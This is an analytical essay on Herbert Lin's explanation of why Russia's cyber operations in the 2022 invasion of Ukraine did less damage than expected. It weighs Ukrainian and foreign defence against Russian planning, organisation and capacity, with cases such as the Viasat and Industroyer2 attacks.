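# Herbert Lin's analysis of Russian cyber operations in the invasion of Ukraine

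## Lin's question and the cyberattacks of 2022

Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Its intelligence services had spent eight years breaking into Ukrainian networks, and many Western officials and scholars had expected them to open the war by blacking out cities and cutting the government off from its troops. Russian hackers attacked often in the following months, but with far less visible effect on the battlefield than expected. Herbert Lin, a scholar of cyber policy at Stanford University, asked why in "Russian Cyber Operations in the Invasion of Ukraine", an article in the fall 2022 issue (volume 7, number 4) of *The Cyber Defense Review*, a journal of the Army Cyber Institute at West Point.

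Lin is a physicist by training, with a doctorate from MIT. According to *Herbert Lin*, his profile at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), he worked for the House Armed Services Committee from 1986 to 1990 and then directed studies of technology policy at the US National Academies until 2014. He has since written at length on offensive cyber operations as an instrument of national policy.

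The full article could not be obtained, so this account of Lin's views relies on a passage quoted by Sivesind (2022) and a short undated notice from CISAC, *Experts puzzled as to why Russia has not launched major cyber attack*. In the quoted passage, Lin writes that the US Department of Defense "asserts a rather broad utility for offensive cyber operations". The department's doctrine manual, Joint Publication 3-12, treats a cyberattack as "a form of fires, similar in principle to artillery or machine-gun fire". Lin's use of "asserts" suggests some reserve about the department's claim. The comparison with artillery makes the question about Russia's cyberattacks more pointed, because Russia's artillery fire in 2022 was heavy and its effects were plain.

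In the CISAC notice, Lin offers three possible reasons why the expected large-scale cyberattack did not happen: the United States may have helped strengthen Ukraine's networks, American hackers may have disrupted Russian hackers, and Russia may have been unable to mount an attack that large. The notice is a single paragraph, and in it Lin gives no evidence for these reasons and does not rank them.

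Many other people were puzzled too. *The Cyber Escalation Fallacy* recounts a Senate hearing in March 2022 at which Senator Angus King told General Paul Nakasone, the head of US Cyber Command, "I expected to see the grid go down". In *Ukraine, Cyberattacks, and the Lessons for International Law*, the legal scholar Kristen Eichensehr sorted the explanations then in circulation into two groups, those in which someone thwarted the Russian attacks and those in which Russia chose not to launch many. Lin's third reason doesn't fit well into either group.

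### Kinds of cyber operation

A cyber operation is any deliberate action through computer networks against another party's systems, whether to spy, disrupt or destroy. A cyberattack is a cyber operation meant to disrupt, damage or destroy systems or data, and the American doctrine likens it to gunfire. Cyber espionage secretly collects information and leaves the system running so that the collection can continue. Lin's passage covers both, since the doctrine also values cyber operations for gathering intelligence and preparing later military action. Both often begin with an intruder getting into a network and staying there, so a defender who finds the intruder may not know which was planned.

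The cyberattacks of 2022 varied a good deal in how much work they took and how long the damage lasted. Defacing a website means replacing its public page with the attacker's message. A denial-of-service attack floods a site or service with traffic so that users cannot reach it, and the site recovers when the flood stops. A wiper is malicious software that permanently deletes data or disables the machine it runs on. The attacker must first get into the victim's network, which takes more work. After the attack, the victim has to rebuild from backups or buy new equipment.

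The US military also counts defensive work as a cyber operation. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* distinguishes offensive operations, which apply force "in and through cyberspace", from defensive ones and from the routine running of the military's own networks. The defensive operations that matter for Ukraine include hunt-forward missions, in which US Cyber Command sends a team, at a partner's invitation, to search the partner's networks for intruders.

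People debating the war compare cyber operations with kinetic weapons, such as missiles and artillery shells, which work by physical force. The larger issue is cyber power, a state's ability to gain military or political advantage through cyber operations and to deny it to others.

### What observers expected of Russia

Ukraine had been the target of some of the most ambitious cyberattacks on record. The National Security Archive's *Ukraine cyber chronology as of November 20 2022* (2022) includes a coordinated attack in 2014 on the country's election commission and media. The security firm CrowdStrike later attributed that attack to a group with suspected ties to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. In December 2015 hackers got into the control systems of Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut power to about 225,000 customers for several hours.

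A year later they struck a transmission station north of Kyiv at midnight, a week before Christmas. The blackout cut the equivalent of a fifth of the capital's power capacity, according to RealClearWorld's *Cyber Operations During Moscow's Invasion* (2022), and experts considered the malware the first to attack physical infrastructure since Stuxnet, which wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges.

The power cuts suggested that Russia could reach the grid. NotPetya followed in June 2017, when Russian military hackers hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It displayed a ransom demand but was really a wiper, because victims could not recover their files by paying. It also spread by itself far beyond Ukraine, which suggested that Russia was not very concerned about harming others. Staff at the shipping company Maersk saw a notice on their laptops that their files "are encrypted". Northeastern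 University's *Russia hasn't launched a massive cyberattack on Ukraine yet* ranks the attack among the worst cyber breaches ever.

The forecasts of Russian cyberattacks made in early 2022 therefore had some basis. Jason Healey, a former White House official at Columbia University, predicted that Russia would probably fire its "opening salvo" through computer networks. William Courtney and Peter Wilson, two analysts at the RAND Corporation, warned that Russia might use cyber tools on a massive scale to create "shock and awe" and break Ukraine's defences or its will to fight. On 12 February Keith Alexander, the founding director of US Cyber Command, said that Ukraine was already facing "the cyber-equivalent of a howitzer", as quoted in *Silicon Shadow* (2025). American officials also worried about their own country. Justin Sherman recalls in the Atlantic Council's *Confronting Russia's Cyber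 Power* (2025) that they feared another NotPetya.

Other forecasters expected something more modest than "shock and awe", and the events of 2022 count less heavily against their view. In *What does 21st-century cyber warfare look like?* (2022), the 24 February edition of the Washington Post newsletter The Cybersecurity 202, the political scientist Aaron Brantly said that hackers were "not going to win the war" but could make it easier, for example by disrupting communications so that orders did not arrive and troops turned up late or in the wrong place. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution stressed how little anyone knew, since no earlier large war had given both sides the chance to use cyber operations throughout their campaigns. Healey similarly said that for the first time a state with real capabilities would "put it all on the line".

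The sceptics Lennart Maschmeyer and Nadiya Kostyuk had argued against the Healey and RAND predictions in *There is No Cyber 'Shock and Awe'*, published in War on the Rocks. They wrote that Russia had used Ukraine as a "giant test lab" for eight years but had gained little strategic value from it, whether it used cyber operations alone or alongside troops. Russia had also launched no major cyber operation before the fighting of 2014, which fits poorly with the theory that states hack as a substitute for force. They conceded that there might have been operations nobody knew about.

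The numbers make the same record look less frightening. The 2015 attack cut power to 225,000 customers for an evening, a small portion of a country of more than 40 million people, although the Post's newsletter said it briefly shut down "large portions of the nation's power grid".

On 18 February 2022, six days before the invasion, Lin sat on an online Aspen Institute panel, *Russian Aggression Toward Ukraine*, with Sandra Joyce, head of intelligence at the security firm Mandiant. Chris Krebs, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, moderated, and his successor Jen Easterly gave the keynote. The show notes that Aspen Ideas published with the recording include Joyce's advice of "extreme technological vigilance" for any organisation with a connection to Ukraine, but nothing that Lin said, so it is unclear whether he shared the general expectation at the time.

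### From January to the eve of the invasion

The first visible attack came on 14 January 2022, while Russian troops were massing on the border. Hackers defaced about 70 Ukrainian government websites with a message telling Ukrainians to "be afraid and expect the worst". Accenture (2022) reported that the intruders had exploited a software flaw at an IT firm that managed the sites and had had access to the networks for months. The defacement was crude, but the prolonged access suggested an intelligence operation.

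Lonergan, Lonergan and colleagues (2022) recount in *Putin's invasion of Ukraine didn't rely on cyberwarfare. Here's why* that a wiper called WhisperGate appeared in Ukrainian networks at about the same time. Like NotPetya, it showed a fake ransom note. It overwrote the part of the disk that a computer needs to start.

On 15 February a denial-of-service attack briefly disrupted two state-owned banks and two military websites. According to Accenture, Ukrainian officials said the attackers also sent people text messages falsely claiming that the banks' cash machines were down, and that the purpose was "to sow panic". That explanation seems right, since a run on the banks might have military value, unlike a bank website failing for an afternoon. Patrick Howell O'Neill, in *The US is unmasking Russian hackers faster than ever* (2022), reported that the White House took only 48 hours to blame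 the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

The Ukrainian government told reporters, including those of NPR Illinois (2022), that the attacks intensified on 23 February. More floods of traffic hit government sites and banks. Lonergan and colleagues note that a second wiper, HermeticWiper, began destroying data the same day. The security firm ESET found it on hundreds of Ukrainian machines. Russian ground forces crossed the border the next morning.

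### The Viasat attack

Roughly an hour before Russian forces invaded Ukraine, hackers attacked KA-SAT, a satellite internet network belonging to Viasat, a US defence contractor whose customers included Ukraine's military and police. In Business Insider's *Russia's cyberattacks in Ukraine have been tame so far*, Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of CrowdStrike, called this the largest cyberattack of the war to that point.

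According to the account Viasat published on 30 March 2022, the attackers entered the network through a badly configured remote-access device on the ground and did not touch the satellite. They then reached the part of the network from which engineers manage customers' modems and sent commands to a large number of modems at once. The commands overwrote data in each modem's memory that it needed to connect. Researchers at the security firm SentinelOne later identified a wiper, which they named AcidRain, that does this kind of damage.

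Viasat counted several thousand affected customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. In Germany, the wind-turbine maker Enercon could no longer remotely monitor about 5,800 turbines, though they kept generating power. Western governments had feared this kind of spillover since NotPetya, but it was much smaller in scale this time because the attack could reach only modems on one network.

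Repairs were slow for many customers. Viasat stabilised the network within days and revived some modems with over-the-air updates. It had to replace others, and by the end of March it had shipped nearly 30,000 new modems to its distributors.

It is much harder to establish how the attack helped the Russian army. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber official, told reporters in March 2022 that it had caused a "huge loss in communications in the very beginning of the war". But in September he told the journalist Kim Zetter that people had misread the remark, and that the Ukrainian military relied mainly on land lines and used the satellite link as a backup. The Star's *Russian cyberwar in Ukraine stumbles just like conventional one* (2023) still reported major disruptions to communications, including military ones. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, in a December 2022 paper on the military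 effectiveness of Russia's cyber operations, judged an effect on front-line communications plausible but unconfirmed.

Both of Zhora's statements served Ukraine when he made them, since the country wanted help in March and had reason to look resilient by September. Settling the matter would require records of which units lost contact, for how long, and what they used instead, but no government has published any. The public evidence doesn't support a claim much stronger than Bateman's. Even so, the Viasat attack is the clearest case in 2022 of Russia using a cyberattack the way the American doctrine describes, against a military communications system and timed to a ground assault.

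### From March to the autumn

The attacks continued in the following weeks, but none of comparable ambition succeeded. On 1 March hackers struck a Ukrainian broadcaster, and a Russian missile hit the television tower in Kyiv the same day. In April Microsoft, which had been helping to defend Ukrainian networks, counted more than 237 operations by at least six Russian-aligned groups, according to Russia Matters' *Why Hasn't Russia Unleashed 'Cybergeddon' in Its War on Ukraine?* (2022). That figure includes espionage and covers all attempts, whether or not they achieved anything. The analyst Allan Liska told Business Insider that the wipers had not spread as widely as people had feared.

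By mid-April experts were drawing opposite conclusions from the same events, Marks (2022) reported in *Some see cyberwar in Ukraine. Others see just thwarted attacks*. Tom Burt of Microsoft called it "full-on, full-scale cyberwar", and two NATO officials argued that the campaign was larger than it looked. Schneider saw "a lot of cyber fizzle, but not a lot of cyber bang". Either side could cite the attack on the power grid that Ukrainian defenders had just blocked, which could have cut off power to two million people.

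Bateman found that the attacks fell off sharply within weeks of the invasion. New tools continued to emerge, however, and *Computer Hacks in the Russia-Ukraine War* (Geers, 2022) lists at least eight families of malware that had appeared by September. Microsoft's analysts wrote in *Preparing for a Russian cyber offensive against Ukraine this winter* that in the autumn, after defeats on the ground, Russia stepped up missile strikes and cyberattacks on Ukrainian civilian infrastructure and also targeted supply chains abroad.

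In one of the autumn attacks, on 10 October, hackers caused a power cut by tripping the circuit breakers at a Ukrainian substation. Russian missiles were hitting energy sites across the country that day. Mandiant did not disclose the cyberattack until November 2023, a year after Lin's article appeared, so in 2022 he had no public evidence of a successful wartime cyberattack on the grid.

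## How Ukrainian defence and foreign help limited the damage

Two of the three reasons Lin's short notice gives for the limited damage concern defence. The United States may have helped strengthen Ukraine's networks, and American hackers may have disrupted Russian ones. In his article, Lin may have favoured the third reason, Russian incapacity. Kerr (2023), in *Assessing Russian Cyber and Information Warfare in Ukraine*, cites the article in a note on the limits of Russian capability and relies on other authors for Ukraine's defences. Evidence for Lin's first two reasons therefore has to come from other authors.

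James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, was much less tentative. In *Cyber War and Ukraine*, published in June 2022, he called Ukraine's better-than-expected defences the "primary reason" Russian cyber operations had achieved so little. He credited years of preparation, foreign partners and fast reactions.

There is far less evidence that American hackers held the Russians back. US Cyber Command disrupted the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda outfit, in 2018, and Kerr reports that many experts suspect something similar happened in Ukraine. American officers have alluded to operations of their own. But Brooks, in *What America Learned from Cyber War in Ukraine*, a Wilson Center study based on interviews with American officials and company staff, found no evidence of a large-scale cyber war between the United States and Russia.

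### Preparation since 2014

In 2014 Ukraine was poorly prepared to defend itself. Brooks describes key legal documents dating from Soviet times, agencies that did not share information, and a government that relied on Russian companies for email and software. But Ukraine had capable individuals, who in May 2014 found malware on the election commission's computers minutes before it would have announced a false victory for a far-right candidate. Russian state television broadcast the false result anyway.

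Ukraine published a national cybersecurity strategy in 2016, after the first blackout, and set up a centre to coordinate its agencies. Foreign help grew at about the same time. The United States promised at least $18 million at three meetings between 2017 and 2020, and in 2020 its development agency, USAID, began a $37 million programme for civilian infrastructure. Soldiers from the California National Guard helped the Ukrainian military monitor its networks and bring them under common control. Brooks's interviewees praised the Guard's work but saw little tangible benefit from the $37 million programme. The pandemic had suspended parts of it, and its goal of building up an industry would take many years anyway.

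Opinions differ on how good the defences were by 2022. The Baker Institute's *Cyber and Information Warfare in Ukraine* cites "ample evidence" that Ukraine's IT community was better prepared than a few years earlier. One industry leader told Brooks that he had rarely seen a Ukrainian organisation run its security the way comparable American ones do. Both could be right. Black (2023), in *Russia's War in Ukraine*, a paper for the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), points out that Russian intruders mostly used stolen passwords and known software flaws. Prompt updates and a second proof of identity at login protect well against these methods.

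### Searching for intruders before the invasion

In a hunt-forward mission, an American team places sensors on the host country's networks and recommends repairs, which the hosts carry out. Cyber Command sent its fourth such mission to Ukraine in December 2021, as Russian troops gathered on the border. Navy and Marine Corps specialists spent about 70 days there and examined three major networks. They left shortly before the invasion and continued to help from abroad.

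According to Black, the search reportedly led to the removal of destructive malware from the networks of Ukrainian Railways, whose trains carried many civilians to safety when the war began. The railways may have avoided disruption like that at a border post in February, when malware disabled the post's systems and officials had to manually process people fleeing to Romania. The railway case is the most specific support for Lin's first reason. Black thinks it "almost certain" that the foreign teams evicted other intruders, but names no other case.

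Russia's own actions also helped the defenders. Black considers the WhisperGate attack of January 2022 a probable mistake, because it used up access to Ukrainian networks and put defenders around the world on alert more than a month before the invasion. Microsoft had already formed a task force of about 100 people, but when it detected WhisperGate, it had no contacts among senior Ukrainian technology officials and had to reach them through the White House. By the next big wiper attack, on 23 February, Microsoft and the Ukrainian officials knew whom to contact.

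### Blocking malware and moving data abroad

Analysts who find new malware can extract a signature, a set of identifying features that security software on other machines can use to detect it. An attack on one victim can then help protect everyone else, if someone distributes the signature quickly. Microsoft was well placed to do this because its products run on so many computers. It alerted the Ukrainian and American governments to the February wiper and worked out how to block it. *Silicon Shadow* recounts that Anne Neuberger, a White House official, asked the company to share what it knew with other European countries.

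Beecroft (2022), in *Evaluating the International Support to Ukrainian Cyber Defense*, argues that only companies of this size could have protected a whole country, because the work depends on defending millions of targets automatically. Governments helped in other ways. For example, Britain's foreign ministry paid commercial security firms and let Ukrainian agencies assign their tasks.

Ukrainian agencies handled much of the defence inside the country. On the day of the invasion, response teams based in and around Kyiv reportedly carried out a plan to disperse across the country, so they would not have to drive through a war zone to reach each victim. In the first week, regulators blocked traffic from hundreds of Russian networks.

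The government was also vulnerable because it kept its records on servers inside Ukraine, and the law prohibited it from moving such data abroad. Black writes that parliament lifted the prohibition on 17 February 2022, a week before the invasion. Brooks puts the change after the invasion, perhaps because the government widened the permission under martial law.

As the invasion began, an executive of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, met Ukraine's ambassador in London to plan the data transfer. The company's portable storage devices reached Ukraine within three days. Within four months, according to *Silicon Shadow*, Amazon had moved 10 petabytes of data, or 10 million gigabytes, to data centres elsewhere in Europe. PrivatBank, which serves 40 per cent of the population, moved 270 applications and its client data off 3,500 servers in under 45 days. Microsoft also moved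 government data, and valued its technical aid up to the end of 2024 at more than $540 million.

Ukrainian officials have said that "not a single registry has stopped operating" because of Russian cyberattacks. But much of the benefit of moving government data to the cloud was protection from missiles. Within days of the invasion, Russian fire destroyed one of the main servers that had held government data. Black notes that the cloud also has its own risks. Organisations often carry old software flaws over with their data, and once missiles cannot hit the data, a cyber operation is the only way left to get at it.

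### Restoring service

When attacks got through, the speed of repair mattered most. In March 2022 hackers hit Ukrtelecom, one of the country's largest telecom providers, and its connectivity fell to 13 per cent of the pre-war level. Specialists from Ukraine's communications security agency, the SSSCIP, restored it within several hours, according to CSIS. Repairs were harder at Triolan, another provider, because the attackers had reset its equipment to factory settings and engineers had to visit some of it in person during the fighting.

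Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, kept Ukraine connected when other links failed. Trucks brought the terminals in through Poland in the first weeks of the war, and officials told Brooks that Starlink came to provide most of the military's and government's connectivity. Brooks presents this partly as a remedy for the Viasat attack, although it is unclear how much connectivity the army lost in that attack. Starlink also made up for physical damage, which Brooks considers the usual cause of outages in important Ukrainian networks.

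Depending on one company was risky. SpaceX's owner, Elon Musk, threatened to cut off the service over payment and said that he had blocked coverage during one Ukrainian operation. In late September 2022, many terminals on the front line stopped working.

### The attempt on the power grid in April 2022

In April 2022, as the Russian army turned from Kyiv to eastern Ukraine, hackers from the GRU tried to cause a regional blackout. They attacked an electricity distributor with Industroyer2, an updated version of the malware used to cut power in Kyiv in December 2016. Such malware switches off substations by sending their equipment the same commands a human operator would. The attackers therefore already needed access to the company's network and some knowledge of how it controlled its equipment.

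Black writes that the defenders detected and neutralised the malware shortly after the hackers had put it to use, so the measures meant to keep the intruders out had failed. Monitoring enabled CERT-UA, the government's computer emergency response team, and the private firms working with it to stop the attack before it could cause the blackout the hackers wanted. CSIS records that they "largely thwarted" it, so there may have been some brief disruption at the substations.

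Black thinks the quick detection suggests that Ukraine had learned to watch its industrial equipment more closely after 2015 and 2016, though he adds that this is a single example from one regional company. The case is also the best evidence that a serious attempt can leave little visible trace, because the power stayed on that April and anyone judging by that alone would have concluded that Russia was leaving the grid alone.

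The same group succeeded at another substation in October. Mandiant's investigators thought the hackers might have been ready to attack up to three weeks earlier and waited for the right time, in which case nobody stopped them during those weeks.

### How much the defence explains

Most public knowledge of these successes comes from the people who achieved them. Beecroft interviewed staff at Microsoft, Google, Cloudflare and BAE Systems, along with British and Ukrainian officials. He reports that Ukrainian officials considered foreign help vital, but he cites an interview with only one of them, the deputy chairman of the SSSCIP. Microsoft announced in its own report that collective defence had "proven stronger than offensive cyber capabilities", and Beecroft lists a wish to show off their abilities among the companies' motives. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's digital minister, said at an Amazon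 event that Amazon's leaders had saved his country's government and economy. He may well have meant it, but he also had good reason to thank a donor whose help Ukraine still needed.

Beecroft gives a figure of about 800 attempted cyber operations up to the end of March 2022 and, from the SSSCIP, more than 1,500 in the first six months of the war. Like Microsoft's count, these figures include spying and failed attempts, so they also don't show how many operations would have done serious harm if nobody had resisted, but they do make it hard to argue that Russia barely tried.

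A count of blocked attempts can overstate how secure a network is. By March 2023, Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, had faced more than 17,000 attempts to break into its networks. Late that year, hackers who had been inside those networks for months took them down.

Ukrainian secrecy also makes the defence hard to assess. An attacker often can't see whether a cyberattack has worked, so Ukraine has been careful not to tell Russia. Black found in March 2023 that Ukraine had disclosed no cyberattack that directly hit military systems except the Viasat attack, though he has no doubt that there were others. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether attacks on military networks were blocked, succeeded in secret or were never tried. The case that the defences worked is stronger for civilian services because, as *Silicon Shadow* argues, people would notice if an essential service collapsed.

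Lewis's paper contains some of the best evidence against his own ranking of the causes. He found that Russia coordinated its cyberattacks poorly with its army, and wrote that the defenders "do not appear to have faced a well-thought-out plan of attack". Because nobody knows how the same defences would have coped with a better-planned attack, it is difficult to call them the primary reason this one failed.

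The IISS and Carnegie assessments are more careful on this point. Black gives Ukraine the "lion's share" of the credit for its defence and thinks the damage could otherwise have been much worse. But he also thinks Russia, expecting a short war, used up much of its access to Ukrainian networks in the first days, and he warns against concluding that defenders have a built-in advantage. Beecroft sees resistance as only one of several factors. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) stressed that the evidence was imperfect because it came from a single war that was still going on.

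The evidence supports Lin's first reason as one substantial cause of the limited damage. His cautious "may have" fits that evidence better than Lewis's "primary", but his wording overstates the United States' role. Everyone Brooks interviewed, most of them Americans, agreed that Ukrainians had done the vast majority of the work on their own systems, and much of the foreign help came from companies.

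Bateman called Russia's low success "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than were necessary to produce it. If he is right, Ukraine would probably have lost more data and had longer outages with weaker defences, but the Russian army might not have benefited much more at the front.

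## How Russian planning and choices limited the attacks

Lin's remaining reason in the CISAC notice was that Russia may have been unable to mount an attack on the scale people expected. In the Hoover Institution podcast episode *Hacks, Attacks, And Pushing Back* (20 June 2023), he said that Russian cyber operations against Ukraine had not had the effect many people predicted, but "it's not for lack of trying".

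Lin was "somewhat surprised" that Russia had not gone after the West earlier. The day before, an attack had taken down the website of the European Investment Bank, and the pro-Russian hacker group Killnet had claimed responsibility. Lin suggested that Russia had held back on purpose because it feared what Western governments could do to Russian networks in return, and that it had told friendly hacker groups to hold back too. He called this speculation more than once and offered no evidence for it.

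Other authors have looked for the causes in Russia's war plans, its organisation and its hopes for Ukraine after a quick victory.

### Restraint towards the West

Events up to late 2022 are compatible with Lin's speculation. Bateman (2022), in *Russia’s Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine*, found no significant disruptive or destructive Russian attack on Ukraine's Western allies until October of that year. The GRU then used ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment, against logistics and transport companies, one of them in Poland. The Viasat attack had already harmed customers in Germany, but as a side effect. Russian espionage against the West stayed level or increased during this period, so the restraint applied only to attacks.

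Fear of retaliation could explain this pattern, but so could other motives. Some of the American and allied officials in Russia Matters's collection of expert opinion thought Putin could not handle a wider war and did not want to give NATO an excuse to enter this one. Others thought he was saving a cyberattack on a NATO country for later. Lin's explanation is narrower because he meant fear of a Western cyber response.

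These motives explain little about the attacks inside Ukraine, where Russia was already shelling cities. They may explain why Russia did not release another NotPetya, since malware that spreads by itself could have reached NATO countries within hours.

### Why a cyberattack takes months to prepare

Most of the arguments about Russian planning depend on how long it takes to prepare a cyberattack that helps an army. The hackers first have to learn which networks matter to the operation and how they are built. Then they have to break in and stay undetected. If they want to disable industrial equipment, they also have to adapt malware to it, as the GRU did with Industroyer2. Finally, they have to coordinate the timing with the troops, and they may lose their access before the attack if someone changes a password or updates a server.

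Lonergan and her co-authors wrote that an operation to shut down another country's air defences or military command takes years of investment. ALSSA, a US military centre that writes guidance for the armed services, compares such work to the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, which the United States prepared for by collecting vast quantities of intelligence. It complains that some military exercises just "sprinkle cyber fairy dust" on difficult opponents.

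Some attacks need much less work. Wilde (2022), in *Cyber Operations in Ukraine*, cites researcher Daniel Moore's distinction between intelligence operations that end in an attack, such as the one on Viasat, and tools that are ready for use in the field, including some wipers. A general-purpose wiper can damage almost any office computer the hackers can reach.

If the order to attack comes late, hackers can use only the tools they already have, on networks they have already broken into. This would likely lead to many crude attacks on whatever was within reach, and few on targets that mattered to the army that week. Russia's attacks in February and March 2022 look much like this, apart from the one on Viasat.

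### Secret plans and a short war

Chris Krebs, the former head of the US cybersecurity agency, suggested in March 2022 that the Kremlin had confined its war planning to a small group that may have excluded the security services' cyber staff. American officials told the Wall Street Journal that Russian strategists had expected to finish the invasion within days and did not appear to have used their toughest cyber weapons. Mieke Eoyang, the Pentagon official in charge of cyber policy, thought the Russians had underestimated how long cyberattacks take to prepare, according to The Hill's *Russia’s cyber forces ‘underperformed expectations’ in Ukraine*.

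Russian hackers had made some preparations, however. Microsoft saw Russian-aligned groups begin to position themselves for a conflict as early as March 2021, eleven months before the invasion. Kerr reports that reconnaissance of Ukrainian networks increased that year, including by a group linked to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. This activity doesn't show that the hackers knew what their access was for, because spies can break into a ministry without knowing of any plan to invade. But the team that timed the Viasat attack to the invasion must have had some notice.

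Bateman thinks neither secrecy nor the expectation of a quick victory did much to limit the attacks. The number and quality of the attacks peaked in the days around the invasion, then declined, and had not recovered nine months later. He reasons that if late notice had been the main problem, the attacks would have started badly and improved as the hackers caught up.

This is a strong argument against the idea that Russia thought a short war would need no cyberattacks. It is weaker against the idea that Russia prepared an opening wave and nothing to follow it, because that would also produce an early peak and a steep decline. Eoyang leaned towards this second idea. According to The Record, she said that Moscow was not ready for so long a conflict and had given up "intensity and sophistication" to rebuild its arsenal and avoid drawing in NATO. Bateman himself places high importance on how slowly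 Russia replaced cyber capabilities once it had used them. A planner who expected to be in Kyiv within a week would have had little reason to worry about replacements, so Bateman disagrees with the planning school less than it appears from his ratings.

### Hacking a substation or shelling it

An attacker who wants to cut power by hacking has to complete all the steps above for each electricity company, and any step can fail. Even if the attack succeeds, engineers may be able to switch the equipment back on by hand, as they did within hours in 2015. An army that uses a missile instead needs the substation's location, a weapon with enough range and a crew to fire it. Substations are large and don't move, so satellite images are enough to choose the point of impact. Air defences may shoot the missile down, but if it hits, the power company has to repair or replace heavy equipment.

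Lonergan and her co-authors concluded that shelling a substation was much simpler for Russia than hacking it from Moscow. Hacking has advantages for an attacker that wants to hide its role or be able to undo the damage. But Bateman found that Russia soon stopped trying to limit physical damage in Ukraine and gained little deniability from its cyberattacks. He estimates that missiles and shells did many times more harm than cyberattacks to almost every type of target that Russia attacked with both.

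Some analysts think Russia wanted to keep the infrastructure intact. The political scientist Christopher Whyte summed up the logic as "don't break what you're about to buy". Krebs pointed to intercepted transmissions which suggested that Russian troops were using Ukrainian phone networks. Bateman gives these explanations little weight as well. Russia hacked and bombed telecommunications systems, struck data centres and broadcast towers, and did little to restore basic services in places it captured, such as Mariupol.

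Russia can't have wanted to preserve a substation and shell it at the same time, but it could have wanted to preserve it at first and shell it later. Sue Halpern of the New Yorker proposed such a shift in March 2022. She suggested that the Kremlin may first have wanted working services for a puppet government, and that malware that could turn off the lights became largely irrelevant once Russia was bombing cities.

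Bateman answers that if Russia had dropped an early policy of restraint, cyberattacks on infrastructure would have increased later, but overall they fell. He allows for one possible exception, the attacks on industrial control systems, which came only in April and July. The October attack on a substation, which was still secret when he wrote, brings the number of attempts to three, all after the advance on Kyiv had failed. This makes the exception look more important than he could have known. But slow preparation would explain the dates just as well. By Bateman's account, work on the July attack had apparently begun by February at the latest.

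### Agencies built for spying and subversion

Wilde starts from Russian military writing of the past thirty years, which rarely uses the word "cyber". The usual term is "information confrontation", a struggle that includes both hacking and propaganda and continues in peace and war. He draws three hypotheses from this literature about why the attacks of 2022 fell short of Western expectations.

One limit was that the Russian army's own force for cyber operations was too new and had a different job. Russia planned its Information Operations Troops in 2014 and publicly acknowledged them only in 2017, when one commercial estimate put them at about 1,000 people. Recruiters looked for recent graduates and young programmers. The force seems to have concentrated on countering foreign propaganda. Wilde thinks its inexperience probably made it harder to combine hacking with a ground campaign.

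According to his second hypothesis, Russia's best hackers worked for agencies that specialized in intelligence and subversion, mainly the GRU and the FSB. Neither had much practice in producing effects when military commanders needed them, and the two were rivals. After Russian hackers broke into the Democratic National Committee in 2016, Moscow arrested several FSB officers for treason, ostensibly because they had exposed the GRU to Western contacts. Wilde suspects that the FSB had the better hackers. It may have been unwilling to damage infrastructure in a country it regarded as home territory, and later unwilling to use up its best remaining exploits, the techniques for taking advantage of software flaws.

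He offers these motives as possibilities, but they fit well with Bateman's point that by December 2022 Microsoft had attributed every destructive attack in support of the war to groups associated with the GRU. If the FSB did have the stronger team, Russia carried out its destructive cyberattacks largely without that team. The Atlantic Council also describes criminals, patriotic hackers and private companies around the Russian state, with different incentives and shifting loyalties. Bateman found little sign that Moscow had mobilised the criminals, whose visible attacks on Ukraine were mostly denial-of-service attacks.

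Wilde's third hypothesis is that the secretive and badly informed planning of the invasion ruined Russia's preparation for the opening phase of the war, which Russian theorists consider decisive. They want the attacker to have identified every target beforehand, cut the enemy off from outside information, disrupted the circulation of money and subjected the population to a massive psychological operation. All of this requires long reconnaissance. But Wilde concedes that the wave of attacks in the first week suggests Russia at least tried to follow its doctrine, and that Ukraine's defences may have blunted the attempt.

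Bateman considers the distance between the hackers and the combat units moderately important. The GRU launched a large, coordinated set of attacks at the start of the invasion, but he saw little cooperation with ground troops afterwards. He doubts that doctrine explains everything, because the GRU's spying, which should have been its strength, seems to have helped the army no more than its attacks did. Russian ground, air and artillery forces also coordinated poorly with one another, so it would have been surprising if the hackers had coordinated with them much better.

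### The size of the force

Among the causes on the Russian side, Bateman gives high importance only to the slow replacement of cyber capabilities and the small size of the cyber force. Russia sent more than 150,000 troops into Ukraine and fired thousands of missiles, but its significant cyberattacks known by December 2022 were a few dozen data deletions and two failed attempts on industrial equipment. He thinks Russia could keep up a militarily useful pace of cyberattacks for a few weeks at most.

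Russia also aimed much of its cyber activity at other countries. Between late February and June 2022, 64 per cent of the Russian activity that Microsoft tracked against known targets was directed at organisations based in Ukraine. Only 2 per cent of Russian attempts to break into customer accounts on Microsoft's online services were directed at such organisations, though few of those customers are Ukrainian. Moscow had reason to target other countries, since it wanted to know what Western governments would do next and sanctions had made it harder to buy foreign technology, which its hackers could try to steal. Bateman doubts that two or three times as many operations against Ukraine would have changed the war.

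The shortage therefore resulted partly from choices Russia had made before the war about how many hackers to train and which agencies should employ them. Russia could not reverse those choices in a few weeks.

### Telling inability from choice

In *Russian Cyber Onslaught was Blunted by Ukrainian Cyber Resilience, not Merely Security*, Kott, Dubynskyi and colleagues (2024) list two theories that are especially hard to tell apart, because outsiders see no attack in either case. One is that Russia saved its most powerful cyber weapons for a war with NATO or for a decisive moment in Ukraine. The other is that Russia never had such weapons.

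Russian orders would be the best evidence of whether Russia held back by choice or was unable to do more. Testimony from a defector or a captured document would establish choice if it showed that commanders refused to let hackers use working access to an important Ukrainian system. Orders that the hackers could not carry out would point to inability. No such documents have become public. Investigators can also look for attack software that Russian hackers never used. Wilde mentions Pipedream, a set of tools for disrupting industrial equipment that Western governments exposed in the spring of 2022, apparently before anyone had used it. He leaves open whether Russia has other unused tools.

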